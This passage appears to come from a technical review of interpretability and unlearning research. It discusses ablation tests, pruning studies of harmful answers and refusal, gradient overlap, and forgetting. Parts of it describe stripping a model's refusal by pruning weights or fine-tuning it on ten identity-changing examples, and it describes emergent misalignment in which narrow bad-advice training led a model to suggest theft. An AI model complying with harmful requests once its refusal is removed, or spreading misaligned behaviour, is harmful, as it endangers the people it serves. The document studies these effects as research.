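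The curvature edit did much more harm to arithmetic and trivia than BalancedSubnet did, while BalancedSubnet did more harm to adjective order and sport. Object counting got worse under both edits, so its decline is weak evidence about low-curvature weights in particular. One exception to the pattern is a set of factual questions about relations such as a country's capital, where the reported score is 74.9 for the original model and 0.268 after BalancedSubnet. This is a large fall whether 0.268 is a fraction or a percentage.

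It is harder to tell whether the curvature edit removed many narrow units or one shared unit. The edit removes components with low average curvature, which suggests that it removed many narrow units. A component that matters to all text has about 100 times the average curvature of an equally sensitive one that matters to 1 per cent of it, so the edit tends to spare widely used components. But a unit that served just arithmetic and factual questions, which make up only part of the training text, could still have low average curvature and be removed.

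The results for individual facts are ambiguous too. Accuracy on rarely mentioned relations, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78 per cent, while accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. One would expect this if rare facts depended on their own narrow directions. It could also happen if all facts passed through one damaged unit and the model's correct answers on common facts beat the alternatives by wider margins.

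BalancedSubnet removed most recitation and spared most arithmetic, but this may not mean that the two use separate weights. When the edited model was given a memorised passage, it often repeated the word "measure" over and over. It may have learned to disrupt its output when it detects such a passage, without losing the weights that store the passage. In that case, we can conclude little from the result about whether recitation and arithmetic share any of those weights.

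Merullo and colleagues found that inputs for the fragile tasks interact more strongly with the low-curvature components, which supports the claim that those components matter. They acknowledge that they can only speculate about why, and that rarely used directions might contain a precise calculation method rather than narrow patterns. They report no control in which they removed random components of the same number and size.

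The regression on random subsets would test the narrow reading directly. A researcher could divide the deleted components into 100 batches, remove a random half in each of many trials, and measure arithmetic, trivia and logical reasoning. Removing batches one at a time would be less informative, because other parts of the network might make up for the loss. If one shared unit caused the joint fall, a few batches should have large coefficients for both arithmetic and trivia, and their components should stay important when divided into new batches. If the narrow reading is right, the harm should be spread over many batches, and the batches that matter for arithmetic should have little relation to those that matter for trivia.

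## Telling a shared representation from a shared step before or after it

Ablation can show that two abilities depend on the same part of a network without showing what that part does. The part may hold information that both abilities use, or it may carry out a step that comes before or after two separate representations.

### Three circuits with the same degradation table

Suppose ability A is naming a country's capital and ability B is naming its currency. Three simple circuits could make both depend on a common unit.

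```
Shared representation:  question --> R --+--> capital

+--> currency

Shared earlier step:    question --> E --+--> P --> capital

+--> Q --> currency

Shared output gate:     question --+--> P --+--> G --> capital or currency
                                   +--> Q --+
```

If the two abilities share a representation, unit R represents the country and both use it. If they share an earlier step, P supplies the capital and Q the currency, but both need unit E, which tracks word order. If they share an output gate, P and Q work independently, and unit G controls whether the network answers or declines.

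Suppose the intact network scores 90 per cent on both tests and guessing scores 10 per cent. A researcher who selects the units that matter most to either A or B will include R, E or G, because both A and B fail without it. All three circuits therefore give the same table of drops, in percentage points.

| Units damaged | Drop in A | Drop in B |
|---|---|---|
| A's units | 80 | 80 |
| B's units | 80 | 80 |

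Random controls and smaller doses won't separate the circuits, because the common unit really is necessary for both abilities in each of them.

R and E are also more alike than the diagram suggests. E holds information about word order that P and Q both use, so E can count as a representation too. R and E differ in what they represent. Someone who claims that A and B share a representation usually means a representation of their common subject, which here is the country, not word order.

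### Tests that separate the circuits

The circuits make different predictions once researchers do more than damage the common unit and score the answers.

| Test | Shared representation (R) | Shared earlier step (E) | Shared output gate (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage P alone | There is no P | Only A falls | Only A falls |
| Damage the common unit, then test recognition in a format that doesn't use G | Both fail | Both fail | Both succeed |
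| Damage the common unit, then decode the answers just before the output | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Damage the common unit, then restore P's normal activation | There is no P | A recovers, B doesn't | Neither recovers |
| Give the common unit its activation from a question about Japan | Both answers become Japan's | Answers may become wrong, but not systematically Japan's | Answers don't change |

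**Varying the place of damage** means ablating one layer or group of units at a time and noting where A and B stop degrading together. Finding a unit that harms only A when ablated doesn't rule out a shared representation further upstream, because the network must still turn "Japan" into "Tokyo" for one question and "yen" for the other. Position is a better clue if A and B degrade together only when the ablation is near the input, which suggests a common earlier step, or only when it is near the output, which suggests a gate. Even this is not conclusive, because the residual stream can carry a representation through many layers.

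**Testing recognition** means asking the network to choose the right capital from a list, or to judge whether a proposed answer is true, instead of producing the answer. If recognition survives, the network probably still has the information. But recognition is often easier than production and may need only a weaker version of the same signal, so the two tests need the same corrections for guessing and difficulty as any other pair of targets.

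**Decoding** uses a probe to look for the answer in the damaged network's activations. The probe should read a layer after the damage, since the information is bound to be present before the damage. Researchers should train the probe on the intact network and apply it unchanged, because a probe trained on the damaged network may find a trace of the answer in a form that later layers can't use.

Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, measured how far presence and use can differ. Their small network predicts features of 350 animals, and a layer of 24 units represents which of 36 kinds of feature it should report. They considered combinations of zeroed units and gave more weight to the combinations that left performance high. If *p*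 is the share of this weight belonging to combinations in which a given unit stays on, the unit's importance is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

A unit that the task requires has *p* = 1 and an importance of 1. A unit that interferes with the task has *p* = 0, which also gives an importance of 1. If turning a unit on or off makes no difference, *p* = 0.5 and the importance is 0. The correlation between a unit's activation and its importance was 0.66, and many very active units had low importance. A probe could read the task from these units even though they contributed little to performing it.

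**Restoring activations downstream** is a more direct test of use. Researchers record the intact network's activations, damage the common unit, and then put the recorded values back at a later point. The share of the loss that this repairs is

recovery = (restored score − damaged score) / (intact score − damaged score).

Suppose the damage lowers both scores from 90 to 10, and restoring P brings A to 86 and B to 12. Recovery is then 95 per cent for A and 2.5 per cent for B, so P must lie between the damage and A's answer, on a path that B hardly uses. If restoring P repairs neither ability but restoring G repairs both, the damage was at the gate. The restored set has to be small, because restoring the whole last layer would repair everything in any circuit.

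The best way to separate R from E is to replace a unit's activation with its activation from another question. Suppose the network is asked for the capital and the currency of France, and the replacement activation comes from a question about Japan. If the network then answers "Tokyo" and "yen", the unit carries information about which country is meant, and both abilities use it. Ablating the unit can't show this, because it makes both answers wrong whatever information the unit held.

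### Skills built on simpler skills

A shared earlier step can itself be a complete skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, built artificial tasks to study this. Each input is a string of ones and zeros, and the network must determine whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones, a property called *parity*. Four simple tasks each use their own four positions, and a composite task uses all 16. Extra digits specify the task.

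The answer to the composite task follows from the answers to the simple tasks. If the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 0 ones, two of the counts are odd, so the total is even. A network that has learned the simple tasks can combine their answers instead of computing the parity of all 16 positions directly.

When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, none learned it within two billion examples. They suggest that networks compute the simple parities in one layer and combine them in the next. In support of this, networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite task less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly.

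If they are right, damaging the neurons for one simple task should also harm the composite task, while damaging only the combining step should leave the simple tasks intact. The degradation table would therefore be asymmetric. Two simple tasks could each be linked to the composite task but not to each other, so a clustering algorithm might group all five even though the simple tasks share no positions.

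Overlap can also occur without any such dependence. In another experiment, networks learned two separate families of tasks that used different positions in the input. Michaud and colleagues removed as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover one family's composite task with brief retraining. Often the other family's composite task partly recovered too. In some networks the pruning separated the two tasks cleanly, and the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Further training on one task, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, could also reduce the overlap. The sharing was therefore a property of particular trained networks, not a requirement of the tasks. Michaud and colleagues describe their main task as "fairly contrived", and how often real skills depend on each other this strongly is unknown.

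### Writing French and understanding it

Language is a natural case for testing recognition separately from production. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* suppressed a single French-specific SAE latent in Google's open model Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU score remained intact. The paper concludes that the intervention biases the model's output without changing its knowledge.

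The comprehension result suggests that the damage affected something on the way to the output, such as a signal that selects the language of the reply, rather than a shared representation of French. If a researcher had tested the same damaged model only on writing French letters, poems and summaries, all three would probably have got worse, and the researcher might have inferred that the model had lost that shared representation.

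This is a single dissociation, so comprehension may just be harder to disrupt than production. Other latents could also carry enough information about French for comprehension but not for production. Restoring the suppressed latent's contribution at later layers would show where production needs it.

### Harmful answers of several kinds

In the harmful-response study, Orgad and colleagues applied several of these tests to the same damage. They asked whether a language model answers harmful requests with one mechanism or with a separate one for each kind of harm. They used Llama-3.1-8B and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, all trained to refuse such requests. Using the selection procedure described earlier, they pruned the weights that most supported harmful answers. These were roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an eight-billion-parameter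 model.

They tested the pruned models on a separate set of requests covering malware, hate speech, physical harm, adult content and privacy violations. A classifier scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a harmless answer) to 1 (a full answer to the harmful request). They also measured the scores with refusal bypassed, because intact models refuse most such requests.

To test whether damage transferred between kinds of harm, they selected weights using examples of one kind and tested the model on another. They first discarded any example that belonged to both, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. In all three models, damaging the weights selected for any one kind of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of every other kind. The sets of weights selected for different harms also overlapped more with one another than with the weights selected for trivia questions,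 where the overlap was close to zero.

This is strong co-degradation, but any of the three circuits would produce it. Malware and hate speech might share a representation of harm, depend on a common earlier step, or pass through the same gate before the output.

#### What the controls exclude

General damage explains little of the result, because the losses in general ability were small compared with the fall in harmful answers. Pruning lowered trivia accuracy from 68 to 64 per cent in Llama and from 69 to 65 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Average accuracy on six reasoning and reading tests fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen.

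Orgad and colleagues also pruned random weights, matched to the selected ones in size and in number within each part of the network. Neither harmfulness nor general ability changed. As with random neurons, this is a weak control. In a harder test, they pruned the next-ranked weights. This reduced harmful answers, but by less than pruning the top-ranked weights did, and the gap was wider in the Qwen models. In Llama, pruning the next-ranked weights also did more damage to the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions.

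The pruning reduced harmful answers much more in one test than in another. On requests from the collection used in selection, Orgad and colleagues found settings that cut Llama's harmfulness score by 97 per cent with refusal removed, while lowering trivia accuracy by no more than ten points. In another test, with 150 requests, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned weights clearly matter for harmful answers, but much of the ability to produce such answers can survive without them.

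The team's failed attempt to separate factual knowledge, mentioned earlier, is another control. When they selected the weights using 1,000 trivia questions, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy in all three models.

The results are also asymmetric, in that pruning for harmful answers largely spared facts, while pruning for facts reduced harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues suggest that factual recall relies on low-level language processing that many behaviours share. Alternatively, specific harmful answers may require facts, much as the composite parity task may require the simple ones. The classifier gives vague answers low scores, so a model that had lost only its facts would also score lower on harmfulness.

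#### Recognising, explaining and refusing

If the pruned weights held a representation of harm that the whole model used, pruning them should also have left the model unable to recognise harmful requests. The table below shows the results for Llama and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and its first four rows show performance with refusal bypassed.

| Measure | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
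|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Explaining why a request is harmful (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that recognition and explanation remain largely intact. That is fair in comparison with harmful answers, which almost disappeared, but after pruning Llama labelled a third of harmless requests as harmful. With harmful and harmless requests weighted equally, Llama's recognition accuracy fell from 98.5 to 84 per cent and Qwen's from 99.5 to 89. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the models kept about 70 and 79 per cent of their advantage over guessing. Recognition probably relied on some of the pruned weights, either directly or indirectly.

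When refusal was not bypassed, the pruned models refused nearly everything that mentioned harm, including requests to explain why something was harmful. Llama's refusal rate for such requests rose from 50 to 100 per cent, and Qwen's from 1 to 99 per cent. Anyone scoring only the visible replies would have concluded that the models had also lost the ability to explain harm, when an overactive output gate would have caused the co-degradation.

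The same gate affected harmless questions about money. Before pruning, Llama gave a long answer to 86 per cent of them. Afterwards it gave a long answer to 12 per cent and refused 70 per cent. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen began 73 per cent of its replies with an apology but still gave a long answer to 93 per cent of the questions, so its knowledge must have survived. Llama's knowledge may well have survived too, even though its score for financial advice would fall sharply.

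Orgad and colleagues then pruned weights that supported refusal. Refusals fell to 11 per cent or less in Llama and 19 per cent or less in Qwen, while the ability to produce harmful answers remained. Pruning the weights that supported harmful answers had earlier left refusal intact, so they report a double dissociation.

A double dissociation between refusing and answering is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than usual. The proof that a single quantity can't produce a double dissociation assumes that both scores rise with that quantity. But refusing and answering are alternative responses to the same request, so a stronger tendency to comply would raise the answering score and lower the refusal score. Shifting that one tendency in opposite directions could therefore produce the pattern. Harmful answers stayed rare in the pruned models even when refusal was bypassed, which is better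 evidence for separate mechanisms.

Refusal was less separate from recognition and explanation. The team pruned refusal in two ways, and after the one that removed far more weights, Qwen recognised only 18 per cent of harmful requests. It could still write fluent explanations, but some were wrong. For example, it objected to a request about pirating software by saying that the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

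The sets of weights that Orgad and colleagues selected for different abilities overlapped little, with Jaccard indices below 3.3 per cent, yet pruning one set could still affect several abilities. When they pruned the weights for explanation in Llama, the model's harmful-answer score fell from 0.55 to 0.03, and it labelled only 17 per cent of harmful requests as harmful. Its replies on these subjects became largely incoherent, but its trivia accuracy stayed within a point of the original. Neither general damage nor overlap among the top-ranked weights can easily account for this. Orgad and colleagues suggest indirect dependencies, which would fit a common step that the model uses whenever it writes about harm.

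After the weights for recognition were pruned from Qwen, the model answered "no" almost every time it was asked whether a request was harmful, for harmful and harmless requests alike. It may have lost the distinction between them, or it may have started answering "no" to this question whatever the request. The second explanation seems more likely, because the same model still refused 81 per cent of harmful requests and scored 4.5 out of 5 for explaining the harm. A probe trained on the intact model could test whether the distinction is still present in the pruned model's later layers.

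#### Looking for the step in the layers

Orgad and colleagues also varied where they damaged the model. They took the weights selected across the whole model and pruned only those in a continuous band of layers, looking for the smallest band that reproduced the full effect to within 0.05 on the harmfulness scale.

For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough, or 11 to 16 per cent of each model. One would expect this of a gate that most requests pass through. For harmful answers, neither the first nor the second half of any model reproduced the full effect. In Llama, it took a band of 16 of the 32 layers, and no band covering half of either Qwen model was enough.

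In Llama, pruning the first half lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41, just above the cut-off of 0.40, while pruning the second half did not change it. This counts against a gate near the output. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, pruning only one half left the score at 0.70 or 0.63, but pruning both lowered it to 0.13. Each half may have been able to compensate for much of what was pruned from the other. Orgad and colleagues accept that these results count against interpreting their main finding as the removal of one step on a pathway.

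After fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models recovered much of their ability to answer harmful requests. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about five kinds of harm, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived pruning. But a second model rated the pruned models' answers less useful to a malicious person than those of unpruned models given the same training. Some had the form of a harmful answer but little content.

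These tests favour a mechanism that turns knowledge into harmful answers, spans many layers and is used for several kinds of harm. They count against the loss of a general representation of harm or a single narrow gate. They don't show whether the model uses the same direction in activation space for malware and hate speech. Pruning can only show that the weights are necessary, not that they form one unified mechanism, as Orgad and colleagues describe them, because R, E and G are all necessary in the three simple circuits.

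Two abilities can also be hard to separate at one stage of a model's training and easy to separate at the next. The team compared two training stages of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints, allowing pruning to lower trivia accuracy by up to ten points. After the model had learned from examples of good replies, pruning reduced harmful answers by 38.5 per cent with refusal removed. After further training to prefer the better of two replies, pruning reduced them by 94.1 per cent. The stages differ in more than one way, so the comparison can't identify what caused the change.

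#### When narrow training spreads

Orgad and colleagues also test a prediction about *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned on bad medical advice, dangerous advice about extreme sports and risky financial advice. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, Qwen trained on the medical advice suggested that she steal from him.

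If different kinds of bad advice depend on common weights, training on one kind will change those weights and affect the others, so removing the weights beforehand should limit the spread. The team selected weights using 1,000 examples from one domain, pruned them, and then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples. Bad behaviour outside the training domain fell substantially. The drop was usually about as large when the weights had been selected using a different domain from the one used for fine-tuning.

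The pruned models gave as much bad advice within the training domain as the unpruned ones did, so a failure to learn the bad advice doesn't explain the reduced spread. Matched random pruning didn't reduce the spread. Pruning sometimes harmed other abilities, and Qwen lost a significant amount of coding ability after pruning for extreme sports.

This is good evidence that the spread depends on weights common to the three domains, though those weights could serve a shared tone or persona instead of a representation of harm. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights they had linked to answering harmful requests, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less. Complying with harmful requests and giving bad advice unprompted therefore seem to depend largely on different weights, even though both are harmful.

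## Reading shared knowledge from unlearning and fine-tuning

In an unlearning experiment, the researcher chooses which knowledge to remove and the training procedure determines which weights change, whereas in ablation the researcher chooses which units to damage. Unlearning is therefore an attractive way to study what a network stores together, because nobody has to locate the knowledge first. But which knowledge degrades together also depends on the loss function, the rest of the training data and the wording of the text.

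### How unlearning methods work

Ordinary training changes the weights θ in small steps that lower the loss L. Each step moves θ to θ − η∇L, where the gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. *Gradient ascent* reverses the sign for the forget set, A:

θ′ = θ + η∇L_A.

The loss has no upper limit, so ascent can keep damaging the model long after it has forgotten A. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested ascent with TOFU, a standard benchmark of facts about invented authors. Three multilingual models scored between 0.55 and 0.62 for general ability before ascent, and all three scored zero afterwards. The score is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so it is zero if any one of them is. If two abilities both get worse in a model like this, general damage is the most likely explanation.

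Most methods therefore add a *retain term* and minimise

forget loss + λ × loss on the retain set,

where λ sets how strongly training protects the retain set. In the same tests, combining ascent with a retain term left Llama 3's general score at 0.59, compared with 0.62 originally, but the model failed TOFU's test of forgetting.

Other methods replace gradient ascent with a milder objective. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) mainly trained models to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. A model could learn this preference without losing the fact.

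A further group of methods redirects activations. Let h(x) be the activations of an intermediate layer on text x, and h₀(x) the same activations before unlearning. A typical loss is

‖h(x_A) − r‖² + λ‖h(x_R) − h₀(x_R)‖²,

where x_A is text from the forget set, x_R is text from the retain set and r is an arbitrary vector, often a random one. The first term moves activations on the forget set towards r, and the second holds activations on the retain set in place. If text about B produces activations similar to those for A at this layer, training is likely to move them as well. Co-degradation under this method therefore reflects similarity at the layer the researcher chose, whereas gradient ascent can change weights throughout the network.

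### When forgetting A harms B

After one small ascent step on A, the change in B's loss is approximately

ΔL_B ≈ η∇L_A·∇L_B.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, forgetting A harms B. If they are perpendicular, B hardly changes, and if they point in opposite directions, B improves.

For a single linear layer, this product splits into two factors. The layer multiplies its incoming activations h by a weight matrix W. Let e be the output error, which measures how fast the loss rises as each output rises. Increasing the weight in row *i* and column *j* raises output *i* in proportion to hⱼ, so the loss rises at the rate eᵢhⱼ. Multiplying A's rate by B's for every weight and adding up the products gives

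ΔL_B ≈ η(e_A·e_B)(h_A·h_B).

The first factor, e_A·e_B, measures whether A and B need the outputs to move in the same direction. The second, h_A·h_B, measures how much the incoming activations overlap.

Suppose A and B have identical activations, h_A = h_B = (2, 1), so h_A·h_B = 5. The step size is 0.01, A's error is (1, 0), and the loss is half the squared length of the error. B's loss starts at 0.5 in all three cases below.

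| Errors | e_B | e_A·e_B | Predicted change in B's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (1, 0) | 1 | +0.050 | +0.051 |
| Orthogonal | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | +0.001 |
| Opposed | (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.050 | −0.049 |

The last two columns differ slightly because the formula ignores terms in η². A and B share their whole activation vector in every row, yet forgetting A harms B, leaves it almost unchanged or improves it, depending on the row. So if B does not degrade when A is unlearned, that is only weak evidence against a shared representation.

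In a language model's last layer, the error is the vector of predicted probabilities, minus 1 in the entry for the correct word. Suppose the model gives Paris, Rome and Madrid probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on two questions with the same activations. If Paris is correct for both, e_A·e_B is 0.375, so unlearning one answer harms the other. If Rome is correct for the second question, the product is −0.375, so unlearning the first answer makes the second more likely, because ascent moves some of the probability of Paris to Rome.

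Overlapping activations don't have to come from shared knowledge either. Let h_A = (3, 1, 0) and h_B = (3, 0, 1), where the first entry reflects the wording of the question and the other two its subject. The dot product is 9 and the cosine similarity is 0.9, all of it due to the wording. Researchers can estimate this contribution by measuring the gradient overlap between A and unrelated facts phrased the same way.

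In a full network, the effects add up over all the weight matrices and all the words in the text, so a positive overlap in one layer can cancel a negative overlap in another. The errors also change during training. When the model predicts a fact with near certainty, the error is close to zero, so the first ascent steps may have little effect, and the overlap at the start may be a poor predictor of later effects.

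### How a retain set hides sharing

A retain term can prevent co-degradation between abilities that share weights. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss gradients for abilities A and B are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Both abilities depend on the first weight in the same way. Without a retain term, gradient ascent on A's loss raises B's loss at the rate 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3.

Now add B to the retain set with λ = 0.6. The update points along

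(2, 1) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (0.8, 1.6).

B's loss no longer rises, because 0.8 × 2 − 1.6 × 1 = 0. A's loss still rises at a rate of 3.2, compared with 5 under ascent alone. The retain term has moved most of the change to the second weight, where A and B need different values. A degradation table would show A's performance falling and B's intact, even though the model uses the first weight for both.

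B doesn't have to be in the retain set for this to happen, because training on any data with a similar gradient will protect it. Xiang and colleagues note that retain sets often come from the same domain as the forget set. In TOFU, for example, the model is trained to forget some invented authors while it continues training on the others, and this continued training probably protects any general ability to answer questions about authors. To look for shared knowledge, a researcher should use a retain set that protects general language ability but contains nothing like B, and repeat the experiment with several values of λ.

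### How the training text groups facts

The way a model first learned a set of facts also affects what it loses together. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same facts about invented people in different texts. One dataset had 862 facts about 100 people and their families, and the other was based on TOFU. Some models saw each fact by itself, while others saw paragraphs that combined several facts. The team then unlearned selected facts, using either gradient ascent or *task vectors*. For the second method, they trained a copy of the model to overfit the forget set and subtracted a multiple of the resulting change from the original weights:

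θ′ = θ − α(θ_overfit − θ).

The researchers varied the strength of the unlearning and measured how much of the other knowledge survived at each level of forgetting. Less survived when forgotten and retained facts had appeared in the same paragraph, and more survived when the forget set consisted of whole paragraphs. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because facts in the same paragraph usually concern the same person or family. A cleaner test kept the same facts in each paragraph but gave each fact its own sentence, which also made individual facts easier to remove. So part of the grouping comes from how the training text combined the facts.

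The unlearning texts used wording the models had not seen in training, so the effect can't come simply from repeating the original paragraph. The models may have built more overlapping representations of facts they read in the same sentence. If so, the facts do share structure, but because of how a document was laid out. Wybitul and colleagues use training to vary entanglement itself.

Training the model on three paraphrases of the forget set also made that set harder to unlearn selectively, while paraphrasing only the retain set made unlearning easier. When unlearning degrades two facts by different amounts, the difference may therefore reflect how many versions of each the model was trained on.

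### How well gradient overlap predicts what changes together

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gradient overlap predicts the effects of *knowledge editing*, which changes one fact in a model by altering its weights. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, a consistent model should also change his main language to Arabic. Researchers call these further changes *ripple effects*. Qin and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the gradients for the original fact and the related one, and correlated it with how well the related fact updated. The highest correlation across GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B was 0.85.

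The failures are more informative than the successes. After the edit, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The edit changed both the original statement and its negation because their gradients were very similar, even though the two should have different answers. When asked about his language, the models also tended to answer "Syria", and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. The representations behind these answers may well overlap, but the overlap follows words and sentence patterns more closely than meaning.

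Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not establish its cause. Their data also fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. The overall correlation can therefore be high even if gradient similarity predicts little within either cluster.

How far a change spreads also depends on the method. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) arranged facts from four school subjects into hierarchies of broad concepts, subtopics and specific entities, then applied editing and unlearning to 13 models. Edits tended to spread too far, especially from broad concepts, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond its target. Both methods were applied to the same models, so stored knowledge can't by itself explain the difference. The unlearning method taught the model a replacement for each fact, so the result may not apply to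 gradient ascent.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, reached a much less encouraging result for gradient overlap. They fine-tuned OLMo models on one of 85 tasks at a time and recorded how much worse each model became at predicting about 140,000 documents from its original training data. The results form a degradation table *Z*, with tasks as rows and documents as columns. Jin and Ren approximated each entry as

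*z*ᵢⱼ ≈ α₁ᵢβ₁ⱼ + α₂ᵢβ₂ⱼ + α₃ᵢβ₃ⱼ,

where the α values belong to the task and the β values to the document. These three terms explained more than 69 per cent of the variation, and the first term alone explained over half.

With only one term, every task damages the documents in the same proportions. For example, if two tasks have α values of 1 and 3, and three documents have β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the rows of the table are (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6, 1.2). The columns are perfectly correlated, so clustering would group all three documents together, even though the table reflects only how harmful each task is and how fragile each document is. Subtracting the one-term pattern before clustering would leave the damage that depends on the pairing of task and document. Documents from Stack Overflow, a programming site, were damaged less when OLMo-7B learned to summarise and more when it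 learned to paraphrase.

Similarity between the task and the document explained almost none of the forgetting. In OLMo-1B, the correlation between forgetting and the dot product of the task and document gradients was 0.061. Jin and Ren also multiplied each document's gradient by the total change in the weights, which gives a first-order prediction of forgetting over the whole training run. The correlation between this prediction and the actual forgetting was −0.003.

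The derivation applies to one small step, so this result doesn't contradict it. Over a full run, the gradients change and the ignored terms add up. The choice of pairs probably matters too. Qin and colleagues compared short statements that were often closely related, while Jin and Ren compared whole tasks with documents of up to 2,048 tokens, most of which had no obvious connection to the task. Gradient overlap is therefore a reasonable way to predict how a small edit will affect a related fact, but a poor way to explain what a model forgot after extensive fine-tuning.

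### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A model that answers wrongly after unlearning may have lost the fact or may be unable to retrieve it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a way to distinguish the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first group. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered 88 per cent of the models' original accuracy. The retraining can't have taught the models the second group of facts, so much of that knowledge must have survived unlearning.

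The same test works after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and finally on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent. Co-degradation alone would suggest that the facts about all 100,000 people depend on one fragile unit.

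But when Zheng and colleagues retrained the damaged model on half of the original questions, accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100 per cent. Even at the end of training on the new people, the same procedure restored 96 per cent. They call this *spurious forgetting* and argue that the model had lost its *task alignment*, the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task.

The recovery can be just as broad in other settings. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refused every harmful request in a safety test, but complied with all of them after training on ten examples that gave it a new identity. Training on ten refusals then restored its safety score to about 99 per cent. Ten refusals could hardly have rebuilt everything the model had learned in its original safety training.

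#### Why unrelated facts disappear and return together

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's hometowns, employers and other details drawn from its own list. They then trained it on new people whose details came from B's list. Recall of B's facts was mostly unaffected, but recall of A's facts collapsed early, partly returned as training continued, and then slowly declined. A's facts never reappeared in the training data, so those that returned must have survived the collapse.

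The two factors in the derivation explain why only A collapsed. Questions about different people's hometowns have similar wording, so the activations for the new facts overlap with those for both A and B. But all the new answers are on B's list, so their errors push the activations for every question in a direction that makes answers on that list more likely. This hides A's answers and does little harm to B's. When the new people's details came from both lists, most of this common push cancelled out, and recall of A and B declined slowly together.

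The facts return because the network rescales its activation vectors to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part of each vector that distinguishes one person from another. Once the network starts to learn the new people individually, this shrinkage hurts its performance on them, so further training reverses the shift.

To test this explanation, Palit and colleagues subtracted the part common to all A's facts about the same attribute from the changes in the network's output scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. So A's facts fell together because of a common direction tied to the form of the question and the list of likely answers, and a shared representation of the people isn't needed to explain the collapse. The slow decline affected each fact separately.

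Palit and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo 2 1B, using real facts that the model could already recall. When they trained it on arbitrary facts about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered. When they trained it on which company makes which product, recall never recovered on its own. They suggest that a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful and training did not reverse it.

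They then removed the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. With continued training alone, the old facts in the product experiment would have looked permanently lost. Palit and colleagues caution that they studied only one pretrained model and that the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

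#### Hidden features and lost features

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe the difference between lost access and lost knowledge in terms of individual features. Let φᵢ be the vector that represents feature *i* in a layer. Its *allocated capacity* is

*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum covers all the features in the layer, including *i* itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. If it has the same length as one other feature and a cosine of 0.5 with it, its capacity is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. At a cosine of 0.9, the capacity falls to 0.55, and anything reading one feature also picks up a strong signal from the other.

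Fine-tuning can rotate a feature towards others or shrink a feature that overlaps with them. Both changes reduce the feature's capacity, and Masip and colleagues treat this loss as irrecoverable. Fine-tuning can also rotate many features together without changing the angles between them. Their capacities stay the same, but later layers still read the old directions, a mismatch the paper calls *readout misalignment*. After a rotation of 60 degrees, a feature read along its old direction appears at half its strength. Adjusting the later layers restores it completely.

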